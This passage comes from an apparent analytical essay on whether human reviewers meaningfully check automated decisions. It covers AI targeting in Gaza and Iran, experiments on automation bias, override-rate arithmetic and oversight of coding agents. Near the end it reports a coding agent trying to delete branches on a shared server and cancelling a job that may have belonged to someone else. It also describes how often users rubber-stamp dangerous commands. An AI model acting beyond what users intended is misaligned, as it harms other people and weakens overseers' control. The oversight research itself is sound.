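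The directive may not apply to software that only proposes targets, because it excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". It does apply to many of the weapons that then hit those targets. Under the directive's definitions, quoted in DefenseScoop (2023), an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further input from an operator, while a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. If software suggests a set of coordinates and an officer approves them, the officer would probably count as the operator who selected the target, despite only having approved it.

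### How Lavender scored people

In April 2024, +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham with the Hebrew news site Local Call, described a program of that name the Israeli army used in Gaza. Lavender was designed to mark suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, as potential bombing targets.

Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants from data that included their social media connections. Fortune (2024), summarising the investigation, adds that the training data also included some civil defence workers, who do rescue work. The program then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many of those characteristics they shared. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list reportedly contained as many as 37,000 names. The length of such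 a list depends on where someone sets the cut-off, so a person made at least one important decision, though not about any particular individual.

According to +972 Magazine, in the early weeks of the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists without finding out why the program had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One officer, in a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), described the human role as a "rubber stamp" and reported spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure that the target was male. Another source, whom Common Dreams quotes as "B.", said that a person had to verify a target "for just a few seconds".

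The officers checked each target's sex because they assumed that the groups' fighters were men, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. The check could catch a case in which the program had confused a man with his wife, but not a male rescue worker whose contacts resembled a militant's. More time would not have helped much if the officers used it only for this check. To do better, they would have needed the intelligence behind the score and some reason to read it.

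The sources also said the army knew that Lavender was right only about 90 percent of the time. This plausibly means that one in ten people on its list was not a militant. It can't mean that Lavender misjudged one in ten of all the people it scored, because Gaza has about two million inhabitants and the program would then have wrongly marked around 200,000 of them, more than five times as many as were on the list. One in ten of the 37,000 people on the list would be 3,700, and most of them would have passed a check that only screened out women. It is unknown how many of them the army then attacked. Nover, in *Israel's lethal AI*, mentions reports that the army used the tool to order strikes on "thousands" of targets.

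+972 Magazine also reported that the army decided in advance to accept the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. If so, commanders had replaced part of the case-by-case weighing with a fixed allowance, which left the approving officer even less to judge.

### What the Israeli army denies

Almost all of this comes from anonymous sources, including the scoring, the length of the list, the lack of a requirement to check, the 20 seconds, the error rate and the civilian allowance. Progressive Hub, which republished the investigation, says there were six sources, all intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI-generated targets. Fortune noted that it could not verify their accounts. Six first-hand accounts are better evidence than one, but the 20-second figure seems to describe one officer's own habit, and other units may have worked differently.

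In 2021 an officer calling himself "Brigadier General Y.S." published a book about humans and machines working together. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, identified him as the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's elite signals intelligence unit. In the book, the officer wrote that people were a "human bottleneck" both in finding targets and in approving them. This shows that a senior officer thought human approval slowed the army down, but it can't show what happened in Gaza two years later.

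Nover notes that the army did not deny Lavender exists. In a statement that the Guardian printed, the army called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definitions. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the army's position is that the data are only advisory and humans make the key decisions.

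The two accounts are partly compatible, because the army described what its analysts must do and the officers described what they did. People can skip a required independent examination when the list is long and their superiors want results. The word "advisory" doesn't settle the matter either, since SCHUFA's credit scores were also advisory on paper. Figures on how many names the analysts removed would be more useful, but the army has published none. If the analysts removed about one name in ten, and most of those had been listed wrongly, the army's description would be convincing.

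### Maven: from data to strike order

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, built on software from the data company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes it as a program that combines data and supports decisions. Senior officials told reporters that the Pentagon relied on it to identify the most important targets in Iran and to help choose the weapons.

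In rough outline, the system puts satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports on a shared map, and image recognition marks objects that may be of military interest. Staff turn a detection, or an entry in an existing database of sites, into a proposed target with coordinates. The software helps them rank the proposals and match each one with a suitable weapon. A commander with the necessary authority approves the strike, and the order goes to the unit that will carry it out. The commander therefore judges a proposal that the software helped prepare, including the choice of target and weapon.

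A 2024 study by Emelia Probasco, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared the Army's 18th Airborne Corps with the targeting staff of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It found that about 20 people using Maven could do the work that some 2,000 had done in Iraq. The study predates the war on Iran, so it doesn't show how many people reviewed targets in that war.

Supporters of the system take the comparison as proof that it removes drudgery, such as copying coordinates from one program to another, and much of the saving probably does come from that. But a team of 20 is 1 percent the size of a staff of 2,000. It can give the same number of targets as much thought only if the larger staff spent no more than 1 percent of its time judging them. Otherwise, some of that judgement is no longer made, or the software now makes it.

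The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, praised AI tools that let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". By July, according to Axios's sources, he was telling Washington that the list of targets had mostly run out.

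### An illustrative calculation

The Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed targets in Iran or how long they took, so the staffing figures here are illustrative. Suppose 20 people review the first day's 1,000 targets, each working a 12-hour shift and doing nothing else. Together they have 240 hours, or about 14 minutes per target. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander must each review every target separately, each has less than five minutes per target.

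If the same 20 people had gone through the list before the war, over 60 eight-hour working days, they would have had 9,600 hours, or nearly ten hours per target.

Readers can therefore infer little about the quality of the review from the number of strikes in a day unless they also know when the review took place. Planners can study a naval base for years, and they probably prepared most of the first day's targets in advance. They can't prepare a strike in advance on a missile launcher that a drone spots in the morning and that may have moved by noon. As a war goes on and the prepared list runs out, more of the targets are likely to be like the launcher, and the lower estimate becomes more realistic.

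### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Iranian officials first counted 168 dead and later 156. The school also taught boys, on the ground floor, though news reports usually call it a girls' school.

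The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, described in Air Force Times, the building was inside the installation's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. Reuters found dozens of online photos of the children and their activities (*Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*). The missiles also hit at least six buildings in the military compound next door. A reviewer who considered the compound as a single target could have been wrong about the school even if they were right about the rest.

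No official American account exists. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible for a Tomahawk missile strike on the school, and that outdated targeting data may have been the cause. Two sources told Reuters (2026) the same about the data, and The Washington Post (2026) reported a probable intelligence error on the target list. All three reports relied on anonymous sources. According to Michigan Public (2026), the military then opened a formal investigation and planned to interview everyone from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike.

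In May, Central Command chief Cooper said that the inquiry into the strike on the Iranian girls' school was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). But investigators had already submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to a July CNN report carried by KEYT. An official said that the delay was due to the need to look further, because the failures went back years and involved several layers. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. In late November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

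A United Nations fact-finding mission of independent experts found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike on the town of Lamerd. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the experts considered the school building the intended point of impact, not a building hit by a stray missile or damaged by a strike next door. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) adds that the experts thought US forces had acted recklessly. The report is not legally binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected it. Rona (2026) argues in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

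The mission's finding about the point of impact fits the explanation in the American newspapers. If the planners' file still described the building as part of the base, the missile could have hit exactly where they aimed it.

### Old data, human review or AI?

Outdated data is the best-supported possible cause. Several news organisations reported it separately, although some may have spoken to the same officials, and the history of the wall makes it plausible. But data in every military database goes out of date, and human reviewers are supposed to notice when it does.

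According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which summarises a CNN report, officials ignored repeated warnings to verify old intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings appeared in the Pentagon's target-development platform. Three sources told CNN that officials had either missed these alerts or chosen not to act on them. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school, and blames flaws in military databases.

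If these accounts are right, Minab was close to the opposite of automation bias. The software recommended caution, but people with the authority to stop and check went ahead. They had at least some of the information they needed and probably enough time, since the building had stood there for years, but the review failed because they used neither.

AI's role is less clear. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* bases the claim in its headline on unnamed sources and calls the early speculation about AI wrong. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* likewise concludes that a chatbot such as Claude apparently did not play a decisive role in choosing the target. But O'Connor refers to media reports that cite US officials and describe over-reliance on AI as one of several causes. In March, more than 120 Democratic House members asked the Pentagon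 whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target, and the Pentagon has not publicly settled the question.

Both explanations may be partly true. An analyst might have entered the wrong description of the school in a database more than a decade ago. Maven could then have contributed to the strike, without mistaking the school for a naval building, by ranking the old entry among hundreds of others and passing it on with a suggested weapon. The software would have made it easier to act on thousands of such entries before anyone had rechecked them.

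The school's website suggests that a reviewer could have found the mistake without secret intelligence. That is easier to see afterwards, when everyone knows which of the 1,000 targets to check. Still, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions.

The usual reply to such criticism is that war leaves little time. That reply is weak here because the attackers chose the date. They may have had good military reasons to strike many places at once and by surprise, but the need for surprise didn't prevent their staff from checking fixed buildings beforehand. The reply is stronger when planners discover a mobile launcher during the fighting. Even then, an army that bought software to speed up its strikes can't simply treat the resulting pace as beyond its control.

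### Are trained staff still deciding?

Defenders of these systems answer the charge of rubber-stamping by arguing that trained analysts, military lawyers and commanders still review targets, while the software gathers and sorts the material faster than clerks could. Someone who spends less time assembling a file has more time to think about it. Slow preparation has no legal advantage, and software that finds a newer photograph or a second source could protect civilians.

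The defenders can also point out that the older process was not safe. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. O'Connor recalls that no AI was involved and that investigators blamed an overwhelmed crew. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He thinks AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up such errors.

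Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, is more worried about the reviewers. He told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to check whether a target is legitimate, which makes meaningful human control harder to ensure. He also warned that a design flaw can easily cause outsized problems because software now does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations. A fault in a shared system can affect every target on the list, not just the files one careless analyst handles, and reviewers who all look at the same screen will tend to miss the same fault.

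Feldstein and Lewis are commenting from outside on a war whose records are secret, so they can't establish how long anyone looked at a given target. The defence has a similar weakness, because it shows that qualified people took part, as qualified doctors did at Cigna, but not that they often rejected what the system proposed. Neither the Pentagon nor the Israeli army has published how many proposed targets its reviewers turned down.

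More accurate targeting would not settle the argument either. Semafor suggests that autonomous weapons could prove safer overall, but adds that autonomy makes more strikes possible. An army that makes fewer mistakes per target but attacks many more targets may still kill more civilians by mistake than before.

The people whose job was to challenge assumptions have lost influence. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon was moving towards carrying out a plan to reduce civilian deaths until Trump administration officials derailed it in 2025. Experts told its reporters that, as a result, military plans face limited scrutiny before an attack. A lawyer or analyst who works only from the target file can confirm that it is complete and consistent, and the file on the Minab school may well have been both. A separate team that asks who uses a building today is more likely to find what is missing from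 the file.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* in The Yeshiva World, though a report from such a small outlet is weak evidence for a change this important. Some targeting experts want software that compares each target with public services such as Google Maps and flags anomalies for a person to examine, The Decoder reports. Such a check might well have flagged the school. But if CNN's sources are right, officials had already ignored alerts about old data. Another alert would help only if someone had to answer it before the strike could go ahead.

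Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the results after a strike, more than in whether a human or a machine made the decision. A military that doesn't check can't know whether its tools have made things better or worse. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

### A rule, a judgement or someone to blame

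A signature has less legal benefit for an army than for a bank, which can escape some of the duties on automated decisions by showing real human involvement. The law of war requires the same verification whether software or an analyst proposed the target, so an officer who signs without checking doesn't make the attack lawful. The signature still satisfies internal procedures that name the person who must approve a strike, and it lets a government assure critics that humans remain in charge.

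According to the anonymous officers who described Lavender, the approving officer did little more than confirm that the target was a man and authorise the bombing. The officer was not expected to judge whether the man was a fighter. The army says its analysts must make that judgement. In the American system, people seem to have had a larger role, since someone had to decide whether to heed the warnings. That was a real decision with terrible results, and it would be misleading to call the involvement of those who made it nominal.

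The officer who gave the final approval may have received a file that described a naval building and omitted the warnings and the note about a school. That officer would have had full authority but the wrong information. Holding that officer alone responsible would create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, because other people maintained the database and dismissed the alerts.

Those others may be hard to prosecute. War crimes generally require intent, though some courts accept recklessness. An officer who honestly trusted the file may have had neither, and the analysts who let the entry go out of date did not decide to attack anything. Any senior officials who knew the intelligence was old and ordered the strikes anyway would be more likely candidates for prosecution, since they had the authority to delay. While the Pentagon keeps the findings secret, outsiders cannot tell whether its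 investigators identified any such officials.

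## How often reviewers catch or overrule a machine

Cigna, the Pentagon and the Israeli army have not published how often their reviewers rejected a proposal, and outsiders rarely know which proposals were wrong. Researchers can know both in an experiment. They also give participants a real task and no reason to approve cases without checking them, so the results show what a sincere reviewer can achieve.

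### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the larger experiments, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in the summer of 2023. It recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The applicants they judged were 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to, based on age, gender, nationality, education, income and an interview score. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

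One group of 460 participants decided alone. Another 477 received recommendations from a "generic" program that took gender and nationality into account, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A third group of 474 received recommendations from a "fair" program that ignored both gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which program they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

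Human oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Professionals who worked alone tended to favour women, while those who used the generic program favoured men. The fair program removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. Despite the warning, participants were as likely to follow the generic program as the fair one.

These reviewers often rejected the program's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, and on average they earned no more than reviewers who received no advice. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a program's advice, rather than automation bias. The program's discrimination still affected the reviewers' choices, because a slight push in the same direction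 over more than 5,000 choices was enough to change the average.

The preferences participants had stated at the start influenced their choices about equally in all three groups. The 13 participants interviewed afterwards put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for guidance on when to override a recommendation. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the project, recommends such guidance and suggests giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

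Nobody measured what would have happened if the generic program had made every choice itself. Because people followed it so loosely, they probably reduced its bias toward men considerably. An employer could fairly call that an improvement on full automation, but noticing the bias and correcting for it would be much better.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), whom Gaudeul and colleagues cite, also found less general deference than automation bias would suggest. They showed people a prediction of a teacher's performance alongside evidence that contradicted it. Some participants thought the prediction came from an algorithm and others from a human expert, and the results gave no evidence of automation bias. In a second experiment, which varied the teacher's ethnic background, participants tended to follow the advice when it predicted poor performance by someone from a negatively stereotyped minority,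 with no significant difference between human and algorithmic advice.

Selective deference is a problem for laws that rely on a reviewer to prevent discrimination, because it makes the reviewer least likely to intervene when a biased program repeats a common prejudice. An employer could miss it by looking only at how often reviewers disagree with the software overall. To detect it, the employer would have to compare disagreement rates for different groups of applicants.

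### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical experiments can test reviewers more directly, because surgery or a panel of specialists can often establish the right answer. In a laboratory study, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for torn knee ligaments in 200 MRI scans. Each clinician read every scan once with an AI system's diagnosis and once without, with a 14-day break in between. The researchers showed the clinicians examples of the system's mistakes and told them not to rely on it completely.

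The clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 percent with the AI. Sports medicine specialists, who had little room to improve, went from 96.5 to 98.2 percent, while doctors without that training went from 79.0 to 95.5 percent.

The researchers attributed 132 of the 290 errors made with AI help (45.5 percent) to automation bias. In these cases, the clinician had read the scan correctly without the AI but gave a wrong answer when the AI was wrong. The same clinicians had made far more errors, about 1,020, without help. With the AI, they corrected 833 readings, more than six times the 132 they changed from right to wrong. Some of the 132 may have had another cause, because people who read a scan twice sometimes change their minds anyway, and the study had no second unaided reading to measure how often that happens.

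The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and none believed that the AI had misled them. So an organisation learns little by asking its reviewers whether they still make their own judgements.

Other studies found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. The review warns against applying these figures directly to hospitals, because the researchers had made up the suggestions.

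A wrong suggestion can also affect what a reviewer sees. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when an AI wrongly suggested a mammogram showed no cancer, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) dropped from 71 to 39 percent. The readers also looked at the cancer less often and for less time. Telling these readers to weigh the evidence against the machine's advice would not help much, because they may never have looked at the evidence.

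Training does not fully protect doctors from a machine's errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians trained in AI, gave half of them error-free recommendations from a language model and the other half flawed ones. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9 percent with the error-free advice and 73.3 percent with the flawed advice, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. No group worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping the first group rather than bad advice harming the second. The trial also had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped.

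The doctors followed bad advice, while the recruiters and bankers ignored good advice. One likely reason is that Dratsch's radiologists had just seen their software get ten cases right, whereas the professionals in the Commission's study never found out how their choices or the program's had turned out, and some complained about this. If so, people will tend to defer most to software that has usually been right, which is also the kind organisations are most likely to buy.

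### Changes to the reviewer's task

Regulators have often suggested that software should explain its advice. According to MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*, Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan said that nobody had yet established whether explanations work. A 2023 trial in the medical journal JAMA tested this with more than 450 clinicians, who diagnosed hospital patients with the help of AI models, some of them systematically biased. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians with a biased model were right 61.7 percent of the time without explanations and 63.9 percent with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

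Newer research has had more success with showing reviewers the evidence rather than the model's reasoning. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, where companies that buy old debts file many of their lawsuits. Most defendants never respond, so the company asks for a default judgment, and court staff check whether its papers meet the legal requirements. The researchers built an assistant that marks each requirement as satisfied or not and highlights the passages in the court file that support its answer.

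Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and then 12 real cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Half of the 408 resulting reviews came from students with the assistant and half from students without it. The assisted students were 6.0 percent more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9 percent faster. In 18 pairs of reviews, the company had asked for more money than its original complaint allowed. The unaided students caught this in 11 pairs and the assisted students in 17.

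The assisted students also caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they accepted a few that unaided students avoided. They were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but only by one to three percentage points, which may have been due to chance. The trial therefore gives good evidence that the assistant helped the students, but much weaker evidence that the students improved on the assistant. It can't show whether the highlighted passages helped, because no group received the recommendations without them.

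A more drastic change is to hide the machine's advice when it is likely to mislead. In the knee study, the AI did more harm than good in the range of scores where it was unsure. The researchers estimated that withholding its diagnosis in that range would reduce automation bias by 41.7 percent. They based this estimate on answers that clinicians had already given without AI, and did not test the method on new readings.

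*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a simulation published in January 2026, found that withholding predictions helped when the human was better at the task than the model, but that showing all of them was better when the model was. Withholding a prediction leaves the case to the human, so it will help in fewer cases as models overtake the people who check them.

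Designers can also ask reviewers for their own answer before showing them the machine's. This is a "cognitive forcing function", a step that makes people think before they accept advice. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* notes that researchers have tested such functions experimentally, but that review articles mostly recommend remedies without evaluating how well they work. Asking for an answer first would at least leave a record, which the organisation could compare with the final decision to see whether the machine had changed the reviewer's mind, but it would also slow the review down.

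The reviewer's effort matters as well as the design. In a hiring experiment, *Check the box!* found that decision quality depended on how thoroughly people verified the software's advice, and its early evidence suggests that employers need to change both the software and the organisation around it. Verifying everything can be hard. In four workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI had graded, less than 15 seconds for each. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to check borderline cases or look for the kinds of mistake they expected from the AI.

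The workshops did not measure how many mistakes each method caught, but the participants' preference is reasonable if some answers are much more likely to be wrong than others. However, the ICO's draft guidance does not accept spot checks. An organisation with a fixed number of reviewers might therefore catch more errors by concentrating on doubtful cases, yet come closer to meeting the legal test by spending a few seconds on every case.

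### Override rates in American courts

In some settings outside the laboratory, reviewers often overrule machines. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, covers the Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts use to estimate whether an arrested person will miss court or reoffend if released. In a trial of the tool, judges who received its recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time. Studies from 2025 also report that people frequently override such recommendations.

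Frequent overrides can make decisions better or worse. One of the 2025 studies found that some judges did better than the algorithm, which implies they knew or noticed something the algorithm did not account for. The review also mentions evidence of longer sentences for Black defendants, which suggests some judges depart from the recommendations because of racial bias. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, people who received an algorithm's advice made more accurate predictions than people without it, but significantly less accurate ones than the algorithm, so they would have done better by overriding it less.

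A 70 percent agreement rate does not mean that the tool determined 70 percent of the decisions, because a judge who would have released someone anyway also counts as agreeing with a recommendation to release. When Grgić-Hlača and colleagues showed people an algorithm's advice in 2019, the participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases, so agreement can be high even when the advice has little influence. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI. But people who agree with correct advice may just be good at the task, so the measure is hard to interpret unless combined with the participants' accuracy, which the experiment also recorded.

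At the opposite extreme, the court in Los Angeles rejected none of a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment on the requirements that Worledge and colleagues audited. The researchers found that six of the requests had defects serious enough to prevent a judgment, such as a debt that was too old to sue over. The requests came from companies rather than a machine, but the reviewers' position is similar because they have about four minutes to check a finished proposal against more than a dozen requirements.

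A perfect reviewer would have rejected those six, or 6.5 percent of the sample. A perfect reviewer's rejection rate can therefore be only a few percentage points higher than that of a reviewer who approves everything.

Accuracy can mislead in the same way. In the experiment, 11 of the 204 cases that each group reviewed had such a defect. Someone who approved every case without opening the file would have been right about 193 of them, or 95 percent. The students were right less often, 81 percent of the time without the assistant and 90 percent with it. They caught most of the fatal defects (8 of 11 without the assistant and 9 with it) but also rejected valid requests. Whether their reviews were better than approving everything depends on how much worse it is to order someone to pay a debt they don't legally owe than to make a company correct its paperwork.

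### What an override rate leaves out

Suppose three offices each use software to recommend yes or no on 1,000 applications, and a person reviews every recommendation. The figures are invented.

| Office | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones the reviewer changes | Right ones the reviewer changes | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 18 | 5 | 2.3% | 7 |
| B | 200 | 20 | 3 | 2.3% | 183 |
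| C | 100 | 30 | 200 | 23% | 270 |

Offices A and B both have an override rate of 2.3 percent, but the reviewer in A finds nine out of ten mistakes and the one in B finds one in ten. A regulator could not tell them apart from the override rate alone. The reviewer in Office C looks the most independent, overriding the software ten times as often, but changes so many correct recommendations that applicants would be better off with the software alone.

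Three numbers are needed to interpret the rate. If *e* is the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that reviewers change, and *f* the share of right outputs that they change, then:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

When there are only two possible answers, the share of decisions that are still wrong after the review is:

remaining errors = *e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*

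Human review reduces errors only if reviewers correct more outputs than they spoil. This is harder when the machine is accurate. If it is wrong in 1 percent of cases, a reviewer who corrects every mistake but also wrongly changes 2 percent of the correct outputs will nearly double the number of errors.

The knee study published enough detail to calculate these numbers. The AI was wrong in 9.1 percent of the 8,000 readings. The clinicians gave the right answer in about 67 percent of those, and a wrong answer in fewer than 1 percent of the readings where the AI was right. They overruled it in only about 7 percent of all readings, but this reduced the error rate from 9.1 percent for the AI alone to 3.6 percent, so a low overrule rate is not enough to show rubber-stamping. When the same clinicians looked at the scans that the AI misread without its advice, they were right about 77 percent of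 them. Seeing the wrong diagnosis therefore lowered their accuracy by about ten percentage points on the cases where they were most needed.

Employers and agencies seldom know the machine's error rate, *e*, because finding it requires an independent check of a random sample, as it would for Cigna's denials. When *e* is known, the override rate alone can be strong evidence that reviewers are missing mistakes. If a machine is wrong in 10 percent of cases and reviewers change only 1 percent of its outputs, they missed at least 90 percent of the mistakes, even if every change they made was correct.

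## AI agents: people who approve actions they did not choose

A radiologist or court clerk who checks a machine's work usually gets one finished recommendation at a time. An AI agent carries out a task by taking many actions itself, so its supervisor may be asked to approve dozens of them in an hour, each depending on the ones before. The supervisor usually set the goal but did not choose the actions.

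### Points of approval

An agent works in a loop. The user describes a goal, and a language model picks an action, such as opening a file. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which uses it to pick the next action. The loop continues until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or a question for the user, or until the user interrupts.

Developers can put a request for approval at several points in this loop. An agent may present a plan before it starts, or ask for permission before each command or before a payment. A person may also review the finished work, such as a report or a change to a program. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that greater capability does not inevitably bring more autonomy, because developers can decide how much an agent does by itself. The same model can therefore have a human in the loop in one product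 and on the loop in another.

AI agents' requests for approval differ in how much the person can judge. A plan is short and arrives while other approaches are still open, so the user can make a real decision. A payment request shows an amount and a recipient, which most people understand. A request to run a command shows a line of code, but the command's safety often depends on facts that aren't in that line.

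Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents that the company logged with its coding agent, Claude Code. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program), and it tried to delete branches on a shared server, though the user may have meant only their own copies. Another said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. To catch either mistake, a user would have had to stop and ask whose branch or job it was.

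### One bug fix, 36 actions

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have written down how an AI assistant should find and fix a bug. Under Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, the assistant must:

1. read the project's documents on the development process;
2. note which version of the code it is examining and locate a bug;
3. try to write a reproducer, a small program that triggers the bug, and stop if the bug turns out not to be real;
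4. write a fix;
5. build the kernel, check that the fix works, and try another fix if it doesn't;
6. record the fix with a detailed message that describes the problem and the solution;
7. find out which maintainers, the developers in charge of that part of the kernel, should receive it;
8. state what it could not build, test or reproduce;
9. determine whether the bug is a security vulnerability, and leave the result for a person to review.

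The assistant must never send anything itself. The procedure therefore contains one mandatory human review, at the end.

In a modest, invented example, the agent takes 36 actions before that review. It reads seven documents and 12 source files, notes the version, then writes three versions of the reproducer and runs each one. It writes two fixes, and for each it builds the kernel, runs the reproducer and runs the project's style checker. It then records the working fix and looks up the maintainers. Nineteen of these actions only read files, so the user would see 17 prompts if the agent had to ask before changing a file or running a command, and would see the result of all 36 actions at once if it didn't.

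The result might be a ten-line change with a clear message, which a competent programmer can read properly, so a single review of the finished work may be better than 17 hurried ones. But the agent also chose which bug to fix, wrote the test used to reproduce it, and discarded its first fix. If the test triggers a different fault from the one described in the message, passing it is little evidence that the described bug is fixed, and the reviewer can't see this from the ten lines. The reviewer would also have to read the test, and perhaps ask why the first fix failed.

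### What users do with permission prompts

Anthropic has published most of the available data on how people supervise a deployed agent. Early in 2026 it reported that users accept 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, gives 97 percent. Anthropic calls the underlying problem approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

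The 97 percent figure doesn't prove that users are inattentive, since most commands are probably safe and Anthropic doesn't say how many were not. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the dangerous command appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

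Anthropic ran the same commands through an automated check, which blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. Of these, a tester had approved 800. Testers blocked only six commands that the check allowed. Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the check alone, and 110 would still have passed.

These testers had less reason to be careful than most users. They were working on someone else's code in an environment built for the study, so they would have lost nothing if a file was deleted. Real users may do better on their own projects, or worse if they are tired and have a deadline. But the decline during a session is harder to attribute to low stakes, because the stakes stayed the same throughout. Anthropic, which sells the product, also benefits when people let it run for longer.

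Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. A model graded the harm. Users also chose which mode to work in, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look less safe than it is. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary ones.

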